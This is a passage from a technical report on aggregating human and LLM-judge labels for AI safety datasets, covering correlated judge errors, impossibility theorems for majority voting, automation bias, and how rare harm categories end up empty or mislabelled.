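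Language models can share errors even when they don't interact. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three datasets. In two datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it was to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. Kohli then measured how strongly each pair of models' errors were correlated across 1,000 items per dataset.

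A standard formula turns the average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0, the result is *k*, and if ρ = 1, it is 1. On the first dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. On the other two datasets they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the first figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

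Correlated errors made the majority vote much less accurate. On the first dataset, it was right for 72.0% of items, hardly more than the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation where the models had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority vote was right for about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On the other two datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

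These were not safety labels, but a similar study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), included safety data. Its judges chose the better of two responses. The main panel's ten judges were five small open models, each prompted in two styles. A second panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
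|---|---|---|---|
| 10 open judges | RewardBench | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| 10 open judges | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.27 | 2.95 |
| 3 frontier models | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| 3 frontier models | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.60 | 1.37 |

Choosing the three frontier models from different companies did not make their errors independent. They averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, against 63% for the open models, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Combining six frontier models with five open ones gave an effective number of 3.83 on RewardBench and 3.11 on the safety data. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

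Voting can still correct some errors. For *PlanGuard* (2026), a guard model for robots and other embodied agents, three experts relabelled 1% of the training data. The majority vote of three models had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 95.65% against the experts' consensus, compared with 89.89% to 91.67% for the individual models.

Correlations across items are evidence about the case where items are random. In a fixed batch, labels can be independent despite shared errors if a team draws its models at random from a pool. But most of the pool will give some items the same wrong label, and drawing more models only makes that label more likely to win. If the team instead uses three particular models, each of which always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the labels for a fixed batch aren't random.

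### Pooling votes that are not independent

Many pooling methods assume that annotators err independently given the true label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system which updates its confidence on this assumption can become arbitrarily sure of a wrong label if its judges share a lasting bias. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each judge approves a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Each approval then triples the odds that the label is correct, so five approvals turn even odds into 243 to 1. But if the judges share a preference for longer answers, for example, all five might have approved a wrong label.

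Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build the dependence into the pooling rule. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes many units that each have two states and influence one another in pairs. Here each judge *j* casts a vote *J<sub>j</sub>*, which could be 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. For a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

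exp(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>J<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> *W<sub>jk</sub>J<sub>j</sub>J<sub>k</sub>*).

The number *h<sub>j</sub>* describes how readily judge *j* votes 1, and *W<sub>jk</sub>* is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote 1 together. If the numbers *W<sub>jk</sub>* are the same for harmful and safe items, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote. If they differ, the most accurate rule also depends on which pairs of judges voted alike.

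In an extreme case, every judge votes 1 half the time whether the item is harmful or safe, so a single vote carries no information. But the judges tend to vote the same way on harmful items, whether 0 or 1, and split about evenly on safe ones. A rule that labels items with lopsided votes as harmful therefore makes fewer and fewer errors as the panel grows. If half the items are harmful, a method that assumes independence is wrong half the time, however many judges there are. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that such a method can also keep making errors as the panel grows when each judge is better than chance. They tested their rule with six language models on judgments of relevance, toxicity and summaries, and it outperformed the standard methods.

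Once its weights are fixed, this is a per-item rule like majority voting, so the exact theorem applies to it.

### A panel that acts like one voter

If three models share all their errors, they give every item the same label. The majority label then always matches each model's label, as it would match a dictator's. But no model is a dictator, because if any one of them changed its label, the other two would outvote it. The rule is still majority voting, and the panel acts like one voter because the models agree.

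When annotators agree often, the pooled label nearly always matches each annotator's own label. The three annotators in AfriGuard agreed on 97% of prompts, so a majority vote among them would match each annotator's label at least 97% of the time. With symmetric i.i.d. labels from ten categories and annotator 1 breaking ties, annotator 2 would match the pooled label on only 19% of items, either by agreeing with annotator 1 (probability 1/10) or by joining annotator 3 to outvote annotator 1 (probability 9/10 × 1/10). Filmus measures closeness to a dictatorship with random labels of this kind, so a panel can look like a dictatorship on real data without counting as one in the theorem.

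The theorem would be false without independence, as an original example shows. Three annotators label four items with three categories and pool their labels by majority, with annotator 1 breaking ties. With probability 1 − *r*, they all submit the same list, drawn at random from the 36 complete lists. With probability *r*, each draws a list independently. Each annotator's own distribution is still symmetric.

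When the lists are identical, the pooled list is complete. When the annotators draw separately, majority voting leaves a category empty with probability 17/72, as calculated earlier. The failure rate is therefore 17*r*/72. For *r* = 0.03, any two annotators agree on an item 98% of the time, and the failure rate is 0.7%. Reducing *r* makes the failure rate as small as we like, but it brings majority voting no closer to a dictatorship, because on independent random labels the result still differs from annotator 1's label in 2/9 of cases.

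This matches the 2020 result on Arrow's theorem for voters who influence one another. For safety labels, the failure rate does not depend on whether annotators agree because an item is clear or because they share a mistake. Both kinds of agreement help fill the categories, though shared mistakes may fill them with the wrong items.

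## Are real pooling rules far from constant?

Filmus's theorem about rare failures covers only rules that are far from constant, meaning that no item gets the same pooled label almost every time. With symmetric random labels, majority voting easily meets this condition, because every category wins each item equally often. But real batches contain items such as a request for instructions on building a gun, which nearly every panel would label "weapons". Majority voting is almost constant on these items. If every category has a few such items, voting can reliably fill all the categories without a dictator, which does not contradict the theorem.

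### Why unanimity cannot replace the condition

Unanimity is too weak to replace this condition, as the earlier example by Filmus showed. In that example, each item keeps a preset label unless all annotators agree on a different one.

Unanimity makes so little difference because it covers few of the possible labellings. Five annotators choosing among 14 categories can label an item in 14<sup>5</sup> = 537,824 ways, and unanimity determines the pooled label in only 14 of them. In one of those 14, the annotators agree on the preset label anyway, so the rule departs from the preset in 13 cases. With symmetric random labels, this happens for about one item in 41,000.

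Those 13 cases matter in the exact theorem because a single failure disqualifies a rule. But a theorem that holds only up to small differences between rules cannot distinguish this rule from one that always returns the preset labels. Filmus therefore restricts how often a rule may return the same label. Mossel had used a similar condition to exclude ranking rules that always output the same ranking.

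### Proposed labels that reviewers rarely overturn

The counterexample resembles a common way of labelling data, in which a model proposes labels and people review them. Reviewers often change few of the labels. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports a check of 128 items from a dataset for guard models. One reviewer agreed with all 128 existing safety labels and the other with 127.

For *ATBench*, five reviewers shared the work of checking all 1,000 records and revised 34 labels for the type of harm. Only unsafe records have such labels, but even if just half the records were unsafe, the reviewers changed fewer than 7% of those labels.

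A low number of corrections can mean that the proposals are good or that reviewers defer to them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much proposals influence people. Five annotators labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. When annotators could not see GPT-4's labels, a majority chose 40% of them. When annotators saw the labels as suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Annotators with suggestions did not work faster or do worse on questions that tested their understanding, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

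The suggestions also changed the size of the categories. The majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and to 19 with them. A model's suggestions can therefore lead people to put many items in a category they would otherwise leave almost empty, although this does not show that the extra items belong there.

How often reviewers correct a wrong proposal depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to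 rely too much on automated outputs.

An original calculation shows what these rates would mean for a panel of five reviewers who work independently:

| Chance that each reviewer rejects a wrong label | All five reject it | At least three reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 37% | 96% |
| 31% | 0.3% | 18% |

Choosing between two harm categories usually means applying definitions, so it is probably more like the second row. If so, a model's proposed labels could be nearly fixed even when a majority of reviewers can overturn them.

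Reviewers do not always defer this much. In *PL-Guard*, they started from Llama Guard's proposals but probably changed many of them, since Llama Guard 3 has a category F1 score of 0.459 against the final labels.

### Measuring constancy with real label frequencies

Whether a rule is nearly constant depends on the labels it receives. When there are more items than categories, the theorem doesn't need symmetry, and constancy is measured with each item's own label frequencies, as in the general theorem by Alekseev and Filmus.

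Suppose an annotator gives item *i* the label *j* with probability μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*j*). For the gun request, μ<sub>*i*</sub> might be 0.9 for "weapons" and small for everything else. A rule is now far from constant if, for every item *i* and category *c*,

Pr[*f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>p</sub>*) = *c*] < 1 − ε,

where each annotator draws a label independently from μ<sub>*i*</sub>. The theorem uses the same frequencies to measure how close a rule is to a dictatorship.

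The other assumptions still apply. Every complete list must have a positive probability, so there must be some chance that an annotator labels the gun request "defamation", if only by mistake. If such mistakes are very rare, the failure rate that the proof allows is even lower.

Using real frequencies can reverse the conclusion about whether a rule is far from constant. In the original example below, five annotators choose among 14 categories for an item with an obvious label. The table shows how often the item gets its most common pooled label.

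| Rule | All categories equally likely | Each annotator picks the obvious label with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or annotator 1's label if there is no majority | 7% | over 99% |
| Preset unless all agree on another label; the preset is the obvious label | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Preset unless all agree on another label; the preset is a wrong label | over 99.99% | 59% |

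With equally likely categories, majority voting is far from constant and the preset rule is almost constant. With the more realistic frequencies, majority voting is almost constant too. But a wrong preset is kept only 41% of the time, because all five annotators choose the obvious label with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59. This assumes that the annotators don't see the preset. Reviewers who see a proposed label may overturn it much less often.

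### Clear items in every category

For an item with an obvious label, the chance that at least three of the five annotators choose it is

0.9<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.991.

Now suppose every category has at least one such item. Consider a second rule that always gives these clear items their obvious labels and decides the rest by majority vote. This is a fixed-label rule, and it differs from ordinary majority voting less than 1% of the time on each clear item and never on the others. Majority voting on this batch is therefore close to a fixed-label rule, so the theorem does not require it to be close to a dictatorship.

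A few clear items per category are enough to make failures very rare. If each of 14 categories has three, a given category loses all three votes with probability 0.00856<sup>3</sup>, or about 6 in 10 million. The chance that this happens to at least one category is about 14 times as high, or 9 in a million. The table repeats this original calculation for less obvious items:

| Chance that each annotator picks the label | Majority of five picks it | Some category loses all three items |
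|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 9 in a million |
| 80% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 6% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 37% |

The true failure rates would be somewhat lower, since a category may win other items, and a label can sometimes win without a majority.

All these figures assume independent errors, but annotators who misunderstand a category may get all its items wrong. In the extreme case, the votes on a category's three items are either all right or all wrong. Even with 90% accuracy, each category then has a 0.86% chance of losing all three items, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the 14 categories rises from 9 in a million to 11%.

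### Categories without a clear item

If three annotators each choose a label with probability 0.6, at least two of them choose it only 65% of the time:

0.6<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4 = 0.648.

Some safety data is contested to about this degree. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, three people compared pairs of items and could call either one riskier or declare a tie. When the items' ratings in the dataset were one level apart on its five-level scale, people ordered them the same way 61.8% of the time. With a gap of two or more levels, this rose to 80.2%.

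Attempts to disguise a harmful request also make labels less certain. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators agreed with the existing safe or harmful label on 72.5% of prompts selected for their difficulty. They changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which often hide their purpose behind an innocent story, but only 7.0% of the others.

Many contested items can keep a category from being empty, just as a few clear ones can, even though no contested item works like a fixed label. Suppose each item in the self-harm category has a 65% chance of getting that label, and the votes are independent. The category is then empty 35% of the time with one such item, about 4% of the time with three, and about 3 times in 100,000 with ten.

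However, the items in the category would depend heavily on who voted. If two panels labelled the same ten items, each would label six or seven as self-harm on average, but only about four would get that label from both panels (10 × 0.648<sup>2</sup> = 4.2). Guard models trained on the two panels' labels would learn from noticeably different sets of examples.

The theorem without symmetry does restrict voting on such a batch, even if all the other categories have clear items. A fixed-label rule needs a fixed item in every category, so majority voting is not close to one here. It isn't close to a dictatorship either, because if the contested items are always either self-harm or violence, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the other two annotators outvote annotator 1 on 24% of them. Majority voting must therefore fail more often than the rate δ that the theorem allows. But δ can be so small that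 this makes no practical difference, as in the earlier calculation for large batches.

### Planted examples

Some teams mix in golden questions, or honeypots, which are items whose correct labels they already know. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) describes how such items reveal annotators' expertise and attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select questions with highly certain answers, which are in effect clear items.

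If a team plants one item from each category and keeps these items in the dataset with their known labels, it has an exact fixed-label rule. No category can then be empty, even if the annotators label all the other items as violence.

But the planted items don't constrain how the team labels the other items, which it could do by majority, by following a single annotator or by no sensible principle. One example of fraud would do little to train a classifier. To guarantee 50 examples in each of 14 categories, the team would have to plant 700 items. And if it used the planted items only to test annotators and removed them before training, it would lose the guarantee.

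*SalamahBench* added 100 defamation prompts to a small category, but these were not planted in this sense, because they went through the same review as the other prompts. A reviewer who rejected the proposed category moved the prompt to "Others", so reviewers could remove prompts from defamation but could not move any there from another named category.

Planted items can still improve the other labels indirectly, by identifying unreliable annotators. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of how image generators handle words with two meanings, each task had a 10% chance of being a planted item, or honeypot, and annotators were blocked for wrong answers. About 2,000 images, or 2% of the dataset, were honeypots.

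A safety team could use the same method to find annotators who don't recognise defamation, but only if those annotators are shown a planted case (a honeypot) of it. If honeypots are spread evenly over 14 categories, so that 1 task in 140 is a defamation honeypot, an annotator who completes 200 tasks has a (1 − 1/140)<sup>200</sup> = 24% chance of seeing none (this report's calculation). If the team then discards all the labels of annotators who fail, an answer to one item can change the pooled label of another. Pooling no longer works item by item, so the theorem does not apply to the process as a whole.

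## If there is no dictator, what does leave a safety category empty?

In practice, a safety category ends up empty mainly because few items belong to it and annotators miss those few. Putting one annotator in charge hardly helps, as a simple model built for this report shows.

Suppose a team draws *m* items at random from a large collection, such as a log of conversations. A share *s* of the collection belongs to one particular category, say self-harm. When an item belongs there, the pooling rule returns that label with probability *a*. Each item drawn then ends up in self-harm with probability *s* × *a*, so the chance that none of them does is

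(1 − *sa*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

This is close to e<sup>−*sam*</sup>, where *sam* is the average number of items the category receives. The model leaves out false positives, which are items given the label by mistake.

For example, let the team draw 5,000 items with *s* = 0.001, so that about five of them concern self-harm. Three annotators each recognise such an item with probability 0.4, independently of one another. At least two of the three do so with probability

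3 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> × 0.6 + 0.4<sup>3</sup> = 0.352.

| Pooling rule | *a* | Chance that self-harm is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three annotators must agree | 0.352 | 17% |
| One annotator decides | 0.4 | 13.5% |
| Any one annotator's label is enough | 0.784 | 2% |
| Perfect recognition | 1 | 0.7% |

A dictator reduces the risk of an empty category only from 17% to 13.5%. The theorem requires its dictator to use every category, but a real annotator who overlooks all five self-harm items never uses the self-harm label.

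Changing the items or the annotators helps much more. If the vote stays but each annotator recognises 60% of the self-harm items, the risk falls to 3.9%. If recognition stays at 40% but the collection contains twice as much self-harm, the risk falls to 3.0%. At 60% recognition, a dictator is worse than the vote, with a 5.0% risk.

The figures for voting assume that all the self-harm items are equally hard to recognise. If annotators instead recognise half of them 80% of the time and never recognise the other half, average recognition is still 40%, but voting finds 45% of the items and leaves the category empty 11% of the time, compared with 13.5% under the dictator. If the three annotators always miss the same items, the category is empty 13.5% of the time under all three pooling rules.

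### How rare harmful items are

In ordinary conversations, a safety category's share can be even lower than one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that the estimates might change.

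With *s* = 0.0005, a random sample of 5,000 messages would contain two or three about suicide on average. In 8% of such samples there would be none, so the category would be empty even if annotators recognised every message about suicide. If each annotator recognised only 40% of them and two of three had to agree, the category would be empty in 41% of samples. For psychosis and mania, the corresponding figures are 61% and 84%.

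Harmful conversations are also unevenly spread over the categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which studies how language models refuse requests, uses 68 harmful prompts from a collection of a million real chats. They cover nine of Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories, with none on elections, intellectual property, non-violent crime, specialised advice or weapons of mass destruction. We cannot tell from this sample how common each hazard is, because the team used some prompts to fill gaps left by another source and capped the largest categories. But the caps should have made room for less common hazards, and these five were still missing.

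Targeted collection, such as that done for the categories with few examples in Aegis 2.0, is effective because it raises *s* directly, which no pooling rule can do.

### Why annotators miss rare items

Rarity can also lower recognition, so *s* and *a* may fall together. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security screeners are also susceptible to this effect, and that it is hard to reduce.

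Majority voting can increase the share of rare cases that labellers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose as the panel grew from one student to seven.

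A two-of-three vote finds an item with probability *r*<sup>3</sup> + 3*r*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *r*), where *r* is each annotator's chance of recognising it. This is less than *r* whenever *r* is below one half. In the self-harm example, *r* is 0.4, so the vote does slightly worse than a single annotator.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that majority voting recovers every category, however rare, as the panel grows, provided that enough annotators recognise each category more than half the time and that their errors are independent given the true label.

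Their tests on existing datasets show both outcomes. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, the majority of about 20 annotators found 92% of the items in the rarer class. On three datasets with several classes, one much rarer than the rest, majority voting found an average of only 18.5% of the rarest class. That average rests on little evidence, because the three datasets have the same class proportions and two give identical results, so they are probably versions of the same data. The results still fit the theory, since majority voting found a third of the rare items in the version with about six labels per item and a ninth in the versions with about 20.

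A category can win a plurality vote with less than half the votes if the other votes are scattered among many categories. But annotators who fail to recognise a harm will often all choose "safe", and then the harm category again needs more than half the votes.

More feedback on rare cases can help annotators recognise them. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform received feedback on a third of the images, those with known answers. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the unlabelled cases but raised more false alarms. A safety team could similarly over-represent rare harms among its golden questions, though it is uncertain whether this works for text, since these experiments all used images.

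### Voting on contested categories

Annotators may also fail to choose a category because they disagree about where it begins. *HateXplain* (2020) is a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the post received the majority label. For 919 posts, the three annotators chose three different labels. The team left these posts out of its analysis, so none counted as hateful even though each had one vote for "hateful".

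*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the individual votes. In the test set, annotators disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", and the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was "hateful" or "offensive". The table shows how the disagreements were distributed. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many posts each category would keep if the team required all three annotators to agree.

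| Majority label | Posts | Posts with disagreement | Left if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 548 | 372 (67.9%) | 176 |
| Hateful | 594 | 300 (50.5%) | 294 |
| Normal | 782 | 278 (35.5%) | 504 |

A stricter rule would remove two thirds of the offensive posts but only about a third of the normal ones. Majority voting shrinks the categories less, because a post that leaves one usually moves to the other, and it left neither close to empty. But the final labels don't show how many of them were decided by two votes to one.

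Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three classifiers, one on majority labels, one on vote shares, and one with a separate output for each annotator. All three matched the majority label on 80% to 83% of the unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% of the others. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since another three annotators might well have produced a different majority on a contested post. More worryingly, the classifier trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong about posts on which annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive". Its average confidence in those errors was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the classifier with separate outputs.

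*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) shows how a threshold above one half affects category sizes. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts for this family of Polish safety classifiers, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. A text counts as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its annotators put it there, and it can belong to several.

| Category | Texts at 60% agreement |
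|---|---|
| Hate and aggression | 988 |
| Sexual content | 895 |
| Self-harm | 796 |
| Vulgarity | 411 |
| Crime | 311 |

These counts alone do not show how many texts the threshold excluded, but a calculation made for this report illustrates its possible effect. With seven ratings, 60% agreement requires at least five votes, while a simple majority requires four. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the category, a text gets at least four votes 71% of the time and at least five 42% of the time. In this example, requiring the fifth vote removes about 40% of the texts that a majority would have accepted.

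Wróbel and colleagues use the threshold only for counting and evaluation. They train the classifiers on the percentages themselves, so a text that 40% of annotators considered criminal still contributes to what the classifier learns about crime.

### Does majority voting silence minorities?

Many researchers object to majority voting because it silences minority perspectives, a problem that has little to do with empty categories. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that majority voting silences these perspectives by treating disagreement as noise, particularly on subjective questions such as toxicity and safety. They reject the idea that annotators are "noisy sensors" that all measure the same truth with some error. They also criticise agreement statistics, because a team can raise its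 score by removing the annotators who dissent.

The review's evidence includes work by Gordon and colleagues on "jury learning", which predicts how differently composed panels would label the same content. Changing the panel's composition changed 14% of the toxicity classifications. However, the review is a qualitative synthesis of 346 papers and does not estimate how often voting overrides a considered minority view.

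A safety team might reply that if it has a clear written policy and trains its annotators to apply it, an annotator who departs from the policy has usually made a mistake, and a vote is a sensible way to correct it. Oesterling and colleagues partly support this reply. They distinguish three sources of disagreement: annotators who misunderstand the task or perform it badly, ambiguous policies, and differences in values. Better training and quality control address the first, and a clearer policy addresses the second. Only the third calls for deliberation about whose views should count.

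For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for how AI agents handle risk, six annotators agreed on how to apply the written definitions before they began, and could see the definitions while they worked. Three of them labelled each of the 243 items. All three agreed on 165 items, two agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11. About two thirds of the items therefore had unanimous labels, compared with about half in the HateXplain test set. The tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the preparation, and the figures do not show whether the remaining disagreements were errors.

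Muhumuza and colleagues examined why HateXplain's annotators disagreed. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, so if careless reading caused the disagreements, those who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Instead, their highlights overlapped about as much as those of annotators who agreed, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. This suggests that many annotators had different thresholds for hate speech. But two people can notice the same slur and one can still misapply the definition, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

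Experts also disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses on mental health were desirable. The reply is therefore strongest when a dataset is meant to record what a particular policy prohibits. It does not settle whether the policy prohibits the right things, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values.

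A silenced minority is not evidence of a dictator. If two of three annotators share a background and always outvote the third, neither is a dictator, because each needs the other's vote. Whether a rule has a dictator depends on what it would do with every possible set of labels, while the complaint that a minority is silenced is about whose labels lose in practice.

The two problems can even pull in opposite directions. In an original example, 20% of a large pool of annotators would call a certain post hateful, and a team draws its panel from the pool at random:

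| Panel | Chance that the post is labelled hateful |
|---|---|
| One annotator, who decides | 20% |
| Three annotators, majority vote | 10% |
| Nine annotators, majority vote | 2% |

As the panel grows, each annotator has less power and the minority view prevails less often. If a single annotator drawn at random chooses the label, the minority view has a chance of prevailing equal to its share of annotators, although that annotator is a dictator in the theorem's sense.

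The reason annotators withhold a label doesn't affect the risk of an empty category. If only 40% of them label an item self-harm, the formula gives the same result whether the other 60% overlooked something or define self-harm differently.

### One item is not enough

Surjectivity requires only one item in each category, which is far too few to train a classifier. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to sort about 97,000 prompts into seven harm categories or none. The smallest category, self-harm, had roughly 1,300 prompts. The team normally gave examples from small categories extra weight in training. When they trained one small classifier without this weighting, its F1 score for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, largely because it defaulted to predicting "safe".

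Some hazards had public examples, but too few to form separate categories. The team therefore merged child sexual abuse with other sexual content, and weapons with violence.

In the original model, a team needs many more items to make a category useful than to keep it from being empty. With *s* = 0.001 and the two-of-three vote, about 13,100 items give a 99% chance of at least one in self-harm. To get 50 on average, the team would need about 142,000. At that size, the chance of an empty category is e<sup>−50</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>. A team that collects enough examples to train on has therefore almost always satisfied surjectivity as well.

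A category can also be full of the wrong items. OpenAI compares the detection of rare conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To include such errors in the model, suppose that each annotator also mistakes 1% of the other items for self-harm. On average, 5,000 items then give the following results:

| Pooling rule | Correct items in self-harm | Wrong items in self-harm |
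|---|---|---|
| Two of three annotators must agree | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| One annotator decides | 2.0 | 50 |
| Any one annotator's label is enough | 3.9 | 148 |

With a dictator, the category is now almost never empty, but about 96% of the items in it are false positives. Voting leaves it empty about 4% of the time and excludes nearly all the false positives. This is a much better reason to prefer voting than anything in the first table, where the two rules hardly differed.

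Real datasets contain many doubtful labels too. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hateful" had no clear target. The researchers didn't review the other posts, so they may have missed errors there, and they may have been inclined to side with the classifier.

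In *Bielik Guard*, hate was the largest harm category and the hardest to learn. The larger of the two classifiers had an F1 score of 0.667 for hate, which had 988 texts, and 0.716 for crime, which had 311. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the low score for hate to the category being subjective and dependent on context. More texts of the same kind would not change that.

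## Which pooling rules fill every category without a dictator?

A pooling rule can fill every category without a dictator if it uses the whole batch to label each item. It can also label items one at a time if an item may have several labels or a share of each category. Rules that use the whole batch sometimes need a tie-break that does not come from the votes. Allowing several labels per item can produce false positives, and shares make the labels vague.

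### The complete labelling with the most agreement

The maximum-agreement rule picks the complete labelling (one that uses every category) that matches the most individual labels. It is a special case of a method that Endriss and Fernández describe. Their method chooses the list of labels with the smallest total distance from the annotators' lists, where the distance between two lists is the number of items they label differently, ignoring items that an annotator skipped. If every list is allowed, this is the plurality rule. The method can also be restricted to lists that satisfy a constraint, which here is that every category must have at least one item.

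In the four-item example, where majority voting left fraud empty, the labels received these votes:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (V) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-harm (S) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fraud (F) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority labelling V, V, S, V matches 8 of the 12 individual labels but leaves fraud empty, and a complete labelling must put some item there. Moving item 1 to fraud gives F, V, S, V, with 7 matches. Moving item 2 instead gives V, F, S, V, also with 7. Moving item 3 also loses one match, but it empties self-harm, and refilling self-harm with item 4 loses another. Two complete labellings therefore tie for the best, with 7 matches each.

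With 10,000 items and 15 categories, there are too many labellings to try them all, but the rule can be treated as a flow problem, a standard kind of problem about sending goods through a network. Each item sends one unit to a category, and every category must receive at least one unit. Sending an item to a category scores one point for each vote that label received for that item, and the best flow has the highest total. Because all the limits are whole numbers, at least one best flow puts each item in a single category, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

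One of these algorithms starts from the plurality labels and repairs them:

1. For each pair of categories, find the item in the first that would lose the fewest votes by moving to the second.
2. Find the cheapest chain of such moves that starts in a category with at least two items and ends in an empty one.
3. Make those moves, and repeat until no category is empty.

In the example, a chain from violence to fraud can be a single move, which loses one vote. It can also go through self-harm, moving item 4 to self-harm and item 3 to fraud, which loses two votes. The search for a chain involves only the categories, so it stays small even when the batch is large.

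The maximum-agreement rule is not a per-item rule. Suppose the tie goes to the labelling that moves the earlier item, so item 1 becomes F. If annotator 3 changes item 2 from V to F, two annotators now call item 2 fraud. The majority labels become V, F, S, V, which is a complete labelling with 8 matches. Item 1 goes back to V, although nobody changed their label for it.

The rule has no dictator either. If two of three annotators submit the same complete list, the pooled result matches that list on every item, whatever the third annotator submits.

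It also respects unanimity, provided that every annotator uses every category. The proof is original:

1. Suppose all *p* annotators label item 1 V, but a best complete labelling puts it in F. Item 1 must then be the only item in F. Otherwise, moving it to V would gain *p* votes without emptying a category.
2. Now move item 1 to V and refill F with an item from a category that can spare one. This can be any category with two or more items, or V itself, which item 1 has just joined. The first move gains *p* votes. Since the original labelling was already the best, the second must lose at least *p*, which can happen only if all annotators agree with that item's current label.
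3. The annotators therefore agree with the current label of every item in V and of every item that shares its category. The remaining items are alone in their categories. Suppose there are *t* of them, including item 1.
4. Every annotator must use those *t* categories. But nobody uses them for item 1, which everyone labels V, or for the items on which everyone agrees. Only *t* − 1 items are left for *t* categories, which is impossible.

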